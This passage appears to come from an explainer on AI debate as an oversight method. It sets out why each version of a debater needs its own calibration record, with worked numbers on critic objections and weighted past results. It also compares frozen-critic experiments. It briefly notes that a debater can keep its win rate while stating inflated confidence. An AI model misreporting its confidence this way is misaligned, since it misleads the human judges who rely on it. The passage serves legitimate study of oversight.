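Suppose 30% of solutions are wrong. An early version of the critic objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, so a solution it objects to has a 66% chance of being wrong. A later version objects to 99% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones, so the chance drops to 32%. A judge who relied on the early record to interpret the later version's objections would reject solutions that are probably right.

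Each version of a debater therefore needs its own record. A version should include the instructions, role and rules as well as the model's parameters, because all of them affect what the debater claims. For example, the Google DeepMind critic was more aggressive and emphatic with a 150-word limit than with shorter limits.

Calibration is easier to check in AI debaters than in human experts, because organisers can put a new version through all the check questions before anyone relies on it. However, questions whose answers have become public since the last version may no longer be usable.

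When checks are scarce, organisers could count older results at a reduced weight. Suppose the previous version was right on 36 of 40 claims at 90% confidence, and the new version was right on 8 of 12. If each old claim counts for a quarter as much as a new one, the combined rate is (9 + 8)/(10 + 12), or 77%. The new results alone give 67%, and weighting all claims equally gives 85%. The right weight depends on how much the training changed the model's calibration, which the organisers can only learn from more checks.

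Waiting until a debater's win rate settles during training doesn't guarantee that its calibration has settled, because it can win just as often while stating higher confidence. The Google DeepMind researchers pitted proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. Judging by win rates, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%, but their calibration could still have changed after that.

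Organisers could instead freeze the critic and train only the proposer, so that the critic's record still applies. The research group Arcadia Alignment found some support for this in July 2026. It generated many solutions and critiques for 28 programming, logic and mathematics questions, then picked the ones that did best with the judge, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Adding a critic often made the chosen solutions more accurate, but picking the most effective critiques gave no clear further gain over ordinary ones.

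In Google DeepMind's preliminary tests, by contrast, training against a frozen critic worked no better than training with no critic, which suggests that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia's method never changed the models' parameters, so its proposer had less opportunity to learn which errors a fixed critic misses. Google DeepMind's August result is therefore the better guide to long training runs, although the researchers reported it only briefly.

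For debates that inform real decisions, organisers can freeze both debaters after training, much as the plan in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used a fixed population of debaters. The city could then build a record over many debates about pipes and other materials, and start a new one only when it replaces a model or changes the rules.
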